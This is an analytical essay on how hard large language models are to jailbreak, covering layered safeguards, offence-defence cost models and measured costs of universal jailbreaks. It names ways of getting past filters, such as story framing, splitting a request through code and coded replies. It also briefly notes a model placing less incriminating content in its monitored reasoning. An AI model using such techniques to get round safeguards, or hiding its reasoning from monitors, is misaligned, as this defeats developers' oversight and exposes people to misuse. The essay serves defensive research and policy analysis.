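# When Does Model Architecture Favour Defenders over Jailbreak Attackers?

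## Jailbreaks and the safeguards they defeat

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to produce text in reply to whatever a person types. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run these models as commercial services. A model that helps a student revise chemistry or a programmer find a bug could also help someone build a weapon or break into a hospital's network, so developers add safeguards. A safeguard is any technical measure that blocks misuse, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring its internals or closing abusive accounts. A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets a model to give help its developer meant the safeguards to block.

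Attackers keep finding new jailbreaks for the most advanced models. Developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it, and the result is a game of cat and mouse, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) concedes that probably no model can ever be fully robust. Some ways of building a model, or the system around it, may still make jailbreaks so hard to find and use that the defender has the advantage, though that advantage may not last once attackers adapt.

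### What counts as a jailbreak

An operator might tell a maths tutoring bot to give hints and never answers. A pupil asks for 17 times 24 and gets a hint. The pupil then asks for a short story in which a shopkeeper sells 17 pens at 24 pence each and reads the total aloud. In the bot's story, the shopkeeper announces 408 pence, which gives the pupil the answer.

*SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), describes the same process in symbols. The attacker takes a request P that the model would refuse and applies a transformation T to produce the jailbreak prompt T(P). The model M returns a response R = M(T(P)). A judge, which in research is often another model, then decides whether R fulfils P. The judge compares R with P rather than with T(P), because T(P) may look nothing like what the attacker wanted. In the pupil's case, P is "what is 17 times 24", T wraps it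 in a story, and the jailbreak succeeds if 408 appears anywhere in the story.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) attributes most of the jailbreaks that people write by hand to two weaknesses. The first is that developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and a role-play or story brings these objectives into conflict. The second is that a model understands many kinds of text that its refusal training didn't include, so it may answer a request in an unusual encoding or a little-used language that it would refuse in plain English. Many leading models now resist most of the well-known jailbreaks of both kinds, as Bengio and colleagues note, but new ones continue to appear.

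Jailbreaks are easy to confuse with prompt injection. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if the user had typed them. This works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection but is the attacker in a jailbreak, so different defences make sense. For example, it is sensible to close the account of someone who keeps trying to jailbreak a model, but not of someone whose inbox contained a malicious email. The terminology is unsettled. Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, complained that an earlier NIST edition had misclassified jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection, and the 2025 edition still uses "direct prompt injection" for some attacks by the user.

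Removing a model's refusals by fine-tuning is a different kind of attack because it changes the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Fine-tuning is further training, and someone who fine-tunes a model on harmful examples can remove its refusals altogether, so that even a blunt request works. The attacker needs some control over the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and so have complete control over them. With a closed model, the attacker may get some control through a fine-tuning service that the developer offers over its API (application programming interface), the channel through which other software sends requests to a model on the developer's machines. Xu and colleagues exclude fine-tuning from their tests to measure only failures that arise from the model's own behaviour.

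The same distinction in access applies to attacks that leave the weights unchanged. An attacker with black-box access sees only the system's responses, including refusals, and can use them to adjust the next attempt. An attacker with white-box access also sees the weights and internal values, and can use them to compute which changes to a prompt would make the model more likely to comply. NIST also recognises an intermediate gray-box category, where the attacker knows some of the design.

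Xu and colleagues apply the terms to defenders too. A black-box defender can only filter inputs and outputs, while a white-box defender can retrain the model and monitor its internals as it runs. A company that keeps its weights private is therefore a white-box defender facing black-box attackers, which is close to the best position a defender can have.

### One request, from account to log

Suppose someone sends a commercial model a disguised request for working ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. Developers run different safeguards, but Anthropic and OpenAI between them describe every stage that follows.

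The request comes from an account. The developer may have checked who owns the account, and may reserve some models for approved customers, as OpenAI does through its Trusted Access scheme. The developer may also consider how the account has been used in the past. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model that refuses a broader range of risky cybersecurity requests when they come from accounts the company has assessed as higher risk. This stage can stop known abusers and people unwilling to identify themselves, but it does little to stop a newcomer with a clean record.

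The system then splits the text into tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model handles as single units, and places them in the context window, which holds the text the model can take into account at one time. The window also holds the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier conversation and any documents the user has attached. Before the model answers, an input filter checks the prompt for harmful text. The filter is usually a classifier, a separate and smaller model. It can stop an open request for ransomware and many poorly disguised ones, but it is weaker against a request that the attacker has broken into pieces and scattered through harmless material. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers beat an earlier Anthropic input classifier this way, by hiding the pieces in computer code.

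If the filter finds nothing, the model itself may still refuse. Developers train models to refuse partly by rewarding responses that human raters approve of, and partly by adversarial training, in which they construct attacks and teach the model to handle them. Refusal training can stop requests that the model recognises as harmful, including jailbreaks similar to those used in training. Because refusals are trained into the weights, an open-weight model keeps them after it is downloaded, unless the user removes them, but it comes without the developer's filters and account checks.

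Many current models write out intermediate reasoning steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor that reads those steps can stop a request whose purpose becomes clear only as the model works through it. OpenAI runs classifiers over the reasoning and actions of its Astra models, mainly to catch the models doing things nobody authorised, but this monitoring is also useful against misuse. It is uncertain how long it will stay useful, because OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought.

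A model computes a large set of internal values for every token it writes. An activation probe is a small detector that reads those values, and it adds almost no computation because the model has to produce them anyway. It can stop a reply whose wording looks innocent if the model's internal state shows harmful content. OpenAI added detectors of this kind to two of its GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, and says the detectors "watch the model and can intervene".

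An output filter reads the model's reply, often a batch of tokens at a time, so it can stop the model partway through. It can block recognisably harmful text no matter what prompt produced it. Attackers respond by having the model answer in coded language, as in Cunningham and colleagues' example of replies that referred to chemical reagents as food flavourings. A filter that reads only the reply may miss this. One that reads the reply alongside the prompt is more likely to catch it, partly because the model's answer often brings the scattered pieces of a request back together.

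A system can respond to a flag at any of these points without refusing outright. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable generally available model at its launch in June 2026, the system passes the request to the older Opus 4.8. SC Media reported that OpenAI may block the output, send the prompt to a less capable model or refer the account for enforcement.

The last safeguard is the log. The developer can review it with slower and stronger classifiers than it could run live, close the attacker's account, and train its filters on whatever got through. These steps can prevent further harmful replies, though they can't undo one the user has already read. The log is also the natural place to catch an attacker who splits a harmful project into harmless-looking questions and asks them in separate conversations, because a filter confined to a single conversation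 has access to only some of the questions.

Academic research concentrates on the middle of this path. Xu and colleagues sort published defences into five groups: input filters, system prompts, fine-tuning, interventions during generation and output filters. None of the groups covers account checks or logs. An attack success rate from that literature usually describes a model with perhaps one defence, so it is a poor guide to how well the same attack would work against all the safeguards described above.

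### The network and the system around it

"Architecture" can mean two things here. Model architecture is the design of the network itself: its size, how it processes its input, how long a context it accepts, whether it reasons before answering, and whether it sends different tokens to different specialised parts called experts. Deployment architecture is everything the developer builds around the network, including the classifiers, interfaces, access rules and logging. Bengio and colleagues make much the same distinction between an AI model and an AI system, as does OpenAI between the "model layer" and the "system level" of its safeguards. Activation probes are part of the deployment architecture but depend entirely on what happens inside the network.

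A question about model architecture also concerns the system-level safeguards around the network, because the defender chooses both and can move effort from one to the other. In 2026, OpenAI strengthened the system level for GPT-5.6, adding activation classifiers and broader coverage of known universal jailbreaks, and for Astra it put further work into the model's own refusals. An attacker has to get past both the refusals and the system-level safeguards to succeed.

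Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 show most clearly how much the safeguards around a model matter, because they share the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public behind the strongest safeguards it had ever applied, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Someone trying to extract an attack tool faces a very different task with each, and none of the difference comes from the network. Cunningham and colleagues go further. When they compare two sets of classifiers that were guarding two different Claude models, they assume that the robustness of the whole system depends mainly on the robustness of its classifiers. That assumption may well hold for systems with strong classifiers, but it cannot hold for an open-weight model running on an attacker's own computer, where there are no classifiers.

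### Why a universal jailbreak matters more than a lucky prompt

A universal jailbreak is a reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. A transferable jailbreak carries over from one model to another, and a technique can be universal without being transferable, or the reverse. Developers worry far more about universal jailbreaks than about isolated failures, mostly because an attacker can use the same technique for many harmful requests.

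Serious harm tends to take many steps. Suppose a plan depends on eight answers and the attacker's jailbreak works one time in ten. Getting all eight will take about eighty attempts on average, each of which goes through the filters and into the log. With a reliable universal jailbreak, the attacker needs only eight attempts. Whoever found it can also reuse it on new targets or give it to people with no skill at prompting. Anthropic gives both of these reasons for counting breadth towards severity in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks.

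At the other extreme, some jailbreaks hardly matter. Anthropic deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, as a safety margin. A prompt that gets only these requests through is a jailbreak by the ordinary definition, but it gives an attacker almost nothing. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's later tests of other models suggest that this jailbreak was real but minor. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

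Anthropic has defined "jailbreak" more narrowly when answering critics. After Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, posted screenshots of Fable 5 discussing explosives and other sensitive subjects, the company told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to bypass its core safeguards and give meaningful assistance. That is a reasonable test of whether anyone should be alarmed, though a developer has an obvious interest in using it.

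The definition of a "universal" jailbreak also varies between studies. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its safeguards requires detailed and accurate answers to the majority of questions in a domain. In a bounty programme for its first constitutional classifiers, Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail. Cunningham and colleagues define the term by a majority of questions, but their main result is that no attack on their final system drew answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. They separately count "high-risk vulnerabilities", which are attacks that drew answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the unguarded model's score on a grading rubric. An attack that drew good answers to seven of the eight questions would be universal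 by the majority definition but would not contradict their main result.

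## What offence-defence balance means for jailbreaks

Better safeguards make jailbreaks more expensive, but they also cost the developer money. If each extra dollar of defence costs attackers only an extra cent, the system becomes harder to break while its developer's position gets worse. Scholars of war have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s. They compare how much an attacker must spend to succeed with how much the defender must spend to prevent it, and call this the offence-defence balance.

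### From armies to computer networks

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) treats a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis as the foundation of the subject. Jervis saw that "offence has the advantage" could mean either that a dollar spent on attack may achieve more than a dollar spent on defence, or that whichever side strikes first may gain by it. Most later writers kept only the first meaning, which is the one that suits jailbreaks because the order of moves hardly varies. The developer releases a system, and attackers then study it as it stands.

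*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to overcome $1 million of defences, the balance is 3:1, which favours the defender.

The ratio depends heavily on the attacker's goal, so it means little unless that goal is stated. In an essay from The Course Correct, the invented nation of Countryland must spend three times as much as mountainous Nationplace to seize half of Nationplace's territory, but only the same amount to seize all of it, because Nationplace has too few people to defend everything at once. Similarly, getting a model to answer one question on a borderline subject may take almost no effort, while getting detailed answers to all eight of Cunningham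 and colleagues' test questions may take a great deal.

The essay also warns that a defender can gain against one opponent without making the whole system safer. A developer who hardens a commercial model may just send attackers to a weaker model that they can download.

Many people assume that offence has the advantage in cybersecurity. Scholars lean that way too but have not reached a consensus, according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025). In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton gave three reasons to doubt the assumption: the value of an operation matters as well as its cost, well-run organisations can defend themselves much more cheaply, and attackers lose much of their advantage when they try to damage physical equipment. She recommended comparing each side's benefits minus its costs. A shorter version, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always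 Favor the Offense* (2017), added that the balance is only meaningful for particular operations between particular adversaries.

Slayton's main evidence is Stuxnet, the computer worm the United States and Israel used to attack Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Breaking into a network is cheap, but sabotaging the centrifuges also required detailed knowledge of how the plant controlled their pressure. That kind of knowledge isn't generally stored on computers, so the attackers needed traditional spies to get it. *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (Slayton, 2017) put the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars for the attackers and only tens of millions for the defenders. The worm set Iran back by less than three months. Yet both sides seem to have valued the nuclear programme at something like $10 billion a year, so neither had much reason to worry about these costs.

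A jailbreak is more like Stuxnet's break-in to the network than its destruction of the centrifuges. Someone who extracts instructions still has to carry them out, and that may be the expensive part. Stuxnet also gives us a reason to doubt that the cost ratio predicts who wins, since a rich developer or a determined government can keep going even when it has to spend more than its opponent.

### Whether anyone can measure it

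Critics of offence-defence theory complained that it had no agreed definition of the balance and no way to measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann wrote partly to answer these critics, and they offered the cost ratio as a definition.

In *Grasping the Technological Peace*, Lieber (2000) challenged the historical evidence for offence-defence theory. He examined railways, the revolution in artillery and small arms, the tank and nuclear weapons. He concluded that technology can occasionally favour one side, but that beliefs about which side it favours have little effect on the likelihood of war. The relevant part for jailbreaks is his challenge to sorting inventions into offensive and defensive ones. A classifier is a defensive tool, but an attacker who obtains a copy can use it to test prompts in private.

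Slayton's doubts about measurement are more serious for jailbreaks. She argues that the balance depends mainly on how skilfully each side manages complex technology and how complex its goals are. Every system is complex in a different way, so an estimate for one is a poor guide to another. Successful intruders also rarely disclose their failed attempts, which are part of the cost. Even her laborious study of Stuxnet, one of the best-documented attacks, produced only order-of-magnitude figures.

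Brandon Valeriano, who reviewed Slayton's work, thought that public breaches and wargames could supply the missing probabilities. Slayton replied that many breaches never become public. She had also asked an organiser of a National Security Agency exercise how many attempts a successful intrusion took, but the organisers didn't count because recording attempts would have distracted the people making them.

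The offence-defence balance is easier to measure for jailbreaks, because a developer can log every attempt, including the failures, and can let many people attack identical copies of a system on the same budget. But the results still depend on the attackers' skill. A system that withstands a team of hired testers may fall in an afternoon to someone with a better idea, so a test measures only how hard the system was to break for the attackers who took part.

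### Level, ratio and slope

People who call a model "hard to jailbreak" usually mean that a successful attack costs a lot. This is the level of attack cost, which is different from the ratio between the attacker's cost and the defender's, and from the slope, which is how much the attacker's cost rises when the defender doubles spending.

Let D be what the defender spends and C(D) the least an attacker must then spend to reach a stated chance of success. The level is C(D), the ratio is C(D)/D and the slope is C(2D)/C(D). When the defender doubles its spending, the ratio stays the same if the slope is exactly 2, rises in the defender's favour if the slope is above 2, and falls if it is below 2, even if attacks become more expensive.

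Older definitions treated the offence-defence balance as a fixed ratio of spending. If the ratio is 3:1, $6 million of attack offsets $2 million of defence, and the same ratio holds for larger sums. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that there is no reason to expect a constant ratio, and they let it vary with the defender's spending. They also invert it, as D/C, so that a larger number means an easier attack. Their companion measure is the success an attacker can expect at a given ratio of spending.

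Suppose one developer has spent $10 million on defence, and a reliable jailbreak of its system costs $1 million. Doubling the spending would raise the cost of a jailbreak to $1.1 million. A second developer has spent only $100,000 and a jailbreak costs $10,000, but doubling the spending would raise that to $30,000. The ratio of jailbreak cost to defence spending is the same for both systems. The first costs a hundred times more to break today, but its slope is much worse, at 1.1 compared with 3. If the second system kept its slope of 3 through seven doublings, its developer would have spent $12.8 million and a jailbreak would cost almost $22 million.

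Real slopes probably don't stay constant for that long. A high level can also be useful in itself, since a price of $1 million deters nearly every amateur. But a report that expert testers needed thousands of hours to break a system shows only the level. To find the slope, researchers need to vary the defence experimentally, as they have done with model size, adversarial training and reasoning time.

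### What happens when both sides invest more

If a country builds a wall along half of its border, an invader can go around the end. Doubling the wall's length would close the border, so the second half adds far more protection than the first. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this with the Maginot Line. These French fortifications stopped short of the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and left open the route that Germany took in 1940.

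They find a similar pattern in the search for zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the defender. In their model, a system has N flaws, and each side finds one flaw per unit of effort, independently of the other, until it has found them all. If each side spends x units of effort, the attacker can expect to hold x(N − x)/N flaws that the defender has missed. That number rises until each side has found half of the flaws, then falls to zero when the defender has found them all.

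The following variant is closer to a search for jailbreaks, though it is only an illustration and its numbers don't describe any real system. There are N separate weaknesses. Both sides search at random with effort x, so they sometimes waste effort on a weakness they have already found. Each side misses any given weakness with probability e^(−x/N). The attacker's expected number of unpatched weaknesses is therefore

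N(1 − e^(−x/N)) e^(−x/N)

where N(1 − e^(−x/N)) is the number the attacker finds and the final e^(−x/N) is the share of those that the defender has missed.

With N = 100, an effort of 10 on each side leaves the attacker with 8.6 unpatched weaknesses, because each side has found about ten and they are mostly different ones. The attacker's total peaks at 25 when each side's effort is 69. At an effort of 300, each side has found about 95 of the hundred, and the attacker's total is down to 4.7. Increasing effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

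The same model gives a level, a ratio and a slope if the attacker's aim is fixed at one unpatched weakness, on average:

| Defender's effort | Attacker's effort needed (level) | Attacker's effort ÷ defender's (ratio) | Rise in attacker's effort if the defender doubles (slope) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.11 | × 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 0.03 | × 2.8 |
| 200 | 7.7 | 0.04 | × 10 |
| 400 | 79 | 0.20 | no effort is enough |

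A developer who doubled spending from 10 to 20 would gain almost nothing and might reasonably conclude that defence was hopeless. Doubling from 200 to 400 would make attacks ten times as expensive. Even then, the attacker would pay only a fifth of what the defender pays, so a defender can have an excellent slope and still have a bad ratio.

These results depend on N, the number of weaknesses. Suppose there are a million and both sides again spend 300 units of effort. The attacker finds about 300 weaknesses, and the defender has patched so few of them that the attacker keeps 299.9 on average. If the defender doubles its effort, the attacker loses less than a tenth of one more weakness. The balance still turns towards defence, but only when each side's effort reaches about 693,000.

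The security researcher Eric Rescorla made essentially this argument about software in 2005. He thought an attacker was unlikely to have found the same flaw as a defender, so defenders who searched for flaws did little to deprive attackers of zero-days. Garfinkel and Dafoe agree that this holds when investment is low enough. The most sophisticated study they knew of supported Rescorla's claim that such overlap is unlikely, but did not settle it.

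The defender needs much less effort if one patch closes many weaknesses. Suppose the million weaknesses fall into 100 families of 10,000, and fixing any member of a family fixes the rest. The defender then needs to find only one member of each family. The formula now applies to families rather than individual weaknesses, so N is 100 again, and at an effort of 300 the attacker has fewer than five families left. N should therefore count the separate fixes the developer has to make, which may be far fewer than the prompts that work.

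If attackers and defenders use the same automated tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that this also favours defence. A developer could therefore benefit from running attackers' tools on its model before release.

In some contests, growing investment by both sides may never start to favour the defender. Suppose a warship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of hitting, and every missile that gets past them hits the ship. One missile in a hundred gets through, so the ship takes one hit on average from 100 missiles and ten from 1,000, even though it fires ten times as many interceptors. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's notation, the expected number of hits is Q·A·(1 − P)^(D/A), where A and D are the numbers of missiles and interceptors, P is the chance that an interceptor hits, and Q is the chance that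 a surviving missile does. If the ratio of interceptors to missiles stays fixed, the expected number of hits grows in proportion to the number of missiles. Similarly, a filter that stopped a random 99 per cent of jailbreak attempts would let more through if an attacker could automate the attempts and make more of them.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that are together enough to produce the shift towards defence. Fully covering a weak point must stop attacks there, enough spending must cover every weak point, and lower spending must leave gaps. The attack as a whole must also succeed if it succeeds at any point, and fail otherwise. I expect the conditions about coverage to be hard to meet for jailbreaks.

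Refusal training may fix a weakness only partly, so that a reworded version of the same attack still works. Each new AI model may also have weaknesses that its predecessor lacked. Covering every weakness may therefore be harder than it is in the zero-day model, which assumes that no new flaws appear during the contest.

### The argument for attacker advantage

A large N is only part of the case that attackers have a built-in advantage. In full, the argument has five premises:

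1. The possible prompts are too many for a defender to cover.
2. Attempts are cheap, and attackers learn from each one.
3. One success is enough.
4. Failed attempts carry no penalty.
5. An attacker can reuse a success.

If all five premises are true, an attacker can search with little effort until a jailbreak works, then spread that effort over many uses, while the developer has to put effort into defending against prompts that nobody may ever send. But whether each premise is true depends on the model's design.

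A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 possible prompts of just ten tokens, which is too many to check one by one. The premise would still be false for a system in which fixing a sample of attacks also stopped kinds of attack the developer had never seen. A filter on the model's output might come close in a narrow domain, because there are far more ways to ask for a particular poison than to make it. But coded replies would make the set of harmful outputs large again. Developers can test the premise by checking whether their fixes also stop attacks that weren't used to design them.

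How much attackers learn from a failed attempt can matter more than what the attempt costs. A combination lock with four dials has 10,000 settings, and a thief who learns only whether the lock has opened may have to try them all. If each dial clicks at the right digit, the thief needs at most 40 tries. A refusal that reveals which safeguard blocked the prompt, or how close the prompt came to succeeding, helps an attacker in the same way. The premise that attackers can learn from failures at little expense would be false for a design whose responses gave them no way to tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt, or one that made each attempt expensive. Withholding that information would also hurt honest users, who want to know why a system has refused them.

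If an attacker needs only one success, the N-weaknesses model seems too favourable to defenders. When each side's effort is 300, the attacker has only 4.7 unpatched weaknesses on average, but the chance of having at least one is over 99 per cent. Both sides would have to raise their effort to about 690 for that chance to fall to around 10 per cent.

If three independent layers of safeguards each let through one attempt in 100, only one attempt in a million gets past all three. However, an attacker who can tell which layer stopped an attempt may be able to beat them one at a time, in about 300 attempts, if the methods that beat each layer can be combined. Layers therefore protect much better when they fail independently and reveal little about which one stopped an attempt. A project that needs many separate answers also requires many successful attacks, unless the attacker has a universal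 jailbreak.

Penalties can make failed attempts expensive. Suppose an attempt costs one cent, so a thousand cost $10. If one failure in 20 gets an account closed, and a replacement costs $50, the same thousand attempts cost about $2,500 more. A system can impose such penalties if it can link failures to a person and penalise that person without also punishing the many users who trip a filter by accident. The attacker's natural response is to stay anonymous. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention a suggestion by Jon Lindsay, a scholar of cyber conflict, that the costs of staying anonymous and of tracing attackers may scale in a way that ultimately favours defenders.

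An attacker who can reuse a jailbreak can spread the cost of finding it over many uses. A jailbreak that costs $100,000 to find costs $100 per use if it works a thousand times, but $20,000 per use if the developer blocks it after five. Developers could limit reuse by detecting and fixing jailbreaks quickly, or by varying safeguards between accounts so that a technique found on one fails on the next, but neither measure helps if a single use does all the damage.

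Some premises matter more than others. If a developer could block all possible attacks, it would hardly matter that attempts took little effort or that failures went unpunished, because there would be no jailbreaks to find. If the developer can only stop people reusing jailbreaks, attacks will continue but take more effort. The developer's options also depend on who holds the weights. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can try as many prompts as they like in private, risks nothing by failing, and can keep using whatever works on a copy that the developer can't patch.

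## What a jailbreak costs and what it delivers

The effort a jailbreak takes depends on how many attempts it needs, and attack success rates often leave that number out. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, to resist jailbreaks. They then attacked it with AutoDAN-Turbo, a program that invents and tries its own jailbreak strategies. The program succeeded on 11.7 per cent of harmful requests with three attempts at each, and on 38.3 per cent with ten.

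Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists the chance that a jailbreak succeeds within one attempt. In November 2026, for requests about chemical weapons, that chance was 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts are independent, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on Astra and about 12 on Neon.

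### Queries, dollars and hours

The simplest unit of attack cost is the query, a single request to the model. Developers can count queries in their logs, but a long disguised prompt that sets off a long chain of reasoning costs far more than a short question.

Measuring attacks in dollars puts long and short queries on one scale and allows a comparison with the defender's spending, but the figures often include only API charges, not the attacker's time. An attacker who has downloaded a model's weights pays no API charges, so compute, the amount of processing a search needs, is a better unit. Expert hours suit attacks that depend on human ingenuity, although one tester may achieve in an hour what takes another a week.

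A developer looking for weaknesses may prefer to count flaws found per thousand queries. This rate is less useful for judging attackers, who may need only one flaw. It also rises with each rewording of the same trick, because every rewording counts as a separate flaw.

Miah and colleagues combine the attacker's budget and success rate into a cost per success:

cost per success = mean budget ÷ attack success rate

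The mean budget is the average effort per harmful request, including those where the attack failed. The Defense Robustness Index is the effort per success against the defended model divided by the effort per success against the same model without the defence.

Suppose an attacker makes 5 queries per request to an undefended model and succeeds half the time. Each success takes 5 ÷ 0.5 = 10 queries. Against the defended model, the attacker makes 20 queries per request and succeeds 4 per cent of the time, so each success takes 20 ÷ 0.04 = 500 queries. That is 50 times as many, so the index is 50. It combines a 12.5-fold fall in the success rate with a fourfold rise in queries per request.

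The defence that Miah and colleagues tested, also called TRACE, makes the model assess the whole conversation before it answers, weighing an innocent reading of the user's intent against a hostile one. They ran seven existing multi-turn attacks on 120 harmful requests. The index ranged from 3.1 against an attack called AMA to 122 against one called ICON.

The figure of 122 is based on only two successes, because ICON succeeded on 1.7 per cent of the 120 requests. A third success would have cut the index to about 81, and a single success would have raised it to over 240. The index also measures only relative cost. If a jailbreak of the undefended model costs one cent, an index of 122 raises that to $1.22.

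The index also leaves out the harmless requests a defence refuses and the extra computation it needs. Miah and colleagues trained another version of TRACE with a simpler reward for avoiding harm and without examples of sensitive but harmless conversations. One of the seven attacks, X-Teaming, succeeded on 0.8 per cent of requests to this version, compared with 20.8 per cent for the full version. But it refused 36.7 per cent of the harmless prompts in one test, compared with 7 per cent for the full version. A developer could get an excellent index by refusing nearly everything. Even the full version writes about 250 tokens of assessment per turn in ordinary conversations, so the developer pays for extra computation when serving honest users as well as attackers.

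### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of their developers, has estimated the dollar cost of jailbreaking four leading commercial models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) first broke jailbreak techniques, mostly public ones, into 67 building blocks: 23 ways of carrying the harmful request, 21 additions such as an appeal to false authority, 17 changes to the encoding or medium, and 6 follow-up messages. These combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. The team drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) put together another 500 by hand.

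The targets were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Trying every variant on every request would have taken more than two million queries, so the team screened the variants in three stages:

1. The variant had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain.
2. It then had to work on at least half of 24 new requests.
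3. Finally, it had to work on at least 75 per cent of all 72.

A variant that passed all three stages counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. The first stage is cheap but discards few good variants. A variant that works on three-quarters of requests has a 97 per cent chance of passing it, while one that works on a tenth has only a 0.5 per cent chance.

Automated graders checked whether each answer complied, was relevant and contained enough harmful detail. When the team compared the graders with human labels on 600 answers, the graders had missed nearly a quarter of the real jailbreaks but had wrongly flagged only 2.3 per cent of the failures. The true number of jailbreaks may therefore be higher than the results from July 2026 suggest:

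| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert variants | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found; at least about $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found; at least about $14,200 |

An expert's variant was 12 times as likely as a random one to be a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5, and 26 times as likely for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Expert and random variants did best in the same domains, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weak points more efficiently.

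FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), misleadingly describes $58 as enough to extract harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. A variant counted even if it worked in only one domain, and random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models.

Filtering is the most likely explanation for the biology results. When Timm and colleagues sent the same requests without any jailbreak, the systems around Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked at least 80 per cent of the biology requests before the model wrote anything, but none of the cyber requests. The network is the same in both domains, so the difference must come from how the developers trained it or from what they built around it. Other defences can also be effective. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every chemical attack even though its system blocked fewer than 3 per cent of the plain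 chemical requests before the model responded.

### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 and $278 are averages. FAR.AI divided its spending on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, whereas a real attacker could stop at the first. Appendix B of the report estimates what that attacker would spend in each domain:

expected cost = price per query × queries per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

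The attacker in this calculation tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if fewer than four succeed, and tests the survivors on the other 95 requests in the full set of 103. If one candidate in ten survives, the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 queries per candidate, about a sixth of the number needed to test every candidate fully. The last term in the estimate raises it when the successful variants are mostly versions of one idea, because the attacker then has fewer separate ideas to find.

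Excluding biology, this method puts the cost of a universal jailbreak at $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Estimates can differ widely between methods. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, FAR.AI's announcement gives an average of $24, while Appendix B gives $206. Both methods rank the models in the same order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the prices.

If nobody has found a jailbreak, the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues instead calculate a minimum cost using the rule of three, a statistical shortcut. If an average of three in every 1,000 random variants were working jailbreaks, the chance of finding none in a pool of 1,000 would be e^(−3), or about 5 per cent. A search of 1,000 variants that finds none therefore gives 95 per cent confidence that working jailbreaks are rarer than about three in a thousand. Timm and colleagues calculate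 that finding one would then cost at least $14,200.

That figure is a minimum for the average cost of a random search, and a lucky attacker could pay much less. If working jailbreaks were exactly that rare, an attacker would have about a 10 per cent chance of finding one after spending a tenth of that amount.

The minimum also depends more on how much FAR.AI searched than on how strong each model is. It is the same for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain, and for the two weaker models in biology. If FAR.AI had tested ten times as many variants and still found nothing, the minimum would have been about ten times higher. The real cost of breaking Claude Fable 5 could be $20,000 or $20 million.

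It could also be far below $14,200 for an attacker who uses other methods. Timm and colleagues excluded dynamic attacks, which repeatedly query a model and adjust to its responses. They acknowledge that these can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stall, but running a separate search for every combination of attack and request would have cost too much. An attacker may need only one successful search against one model.

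In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated black-box search, against the Anthropic classifiers guarding three older Claude models. The attack got 92 to 100 per cent of the researchers' harmful biology prompts past the classifiers.

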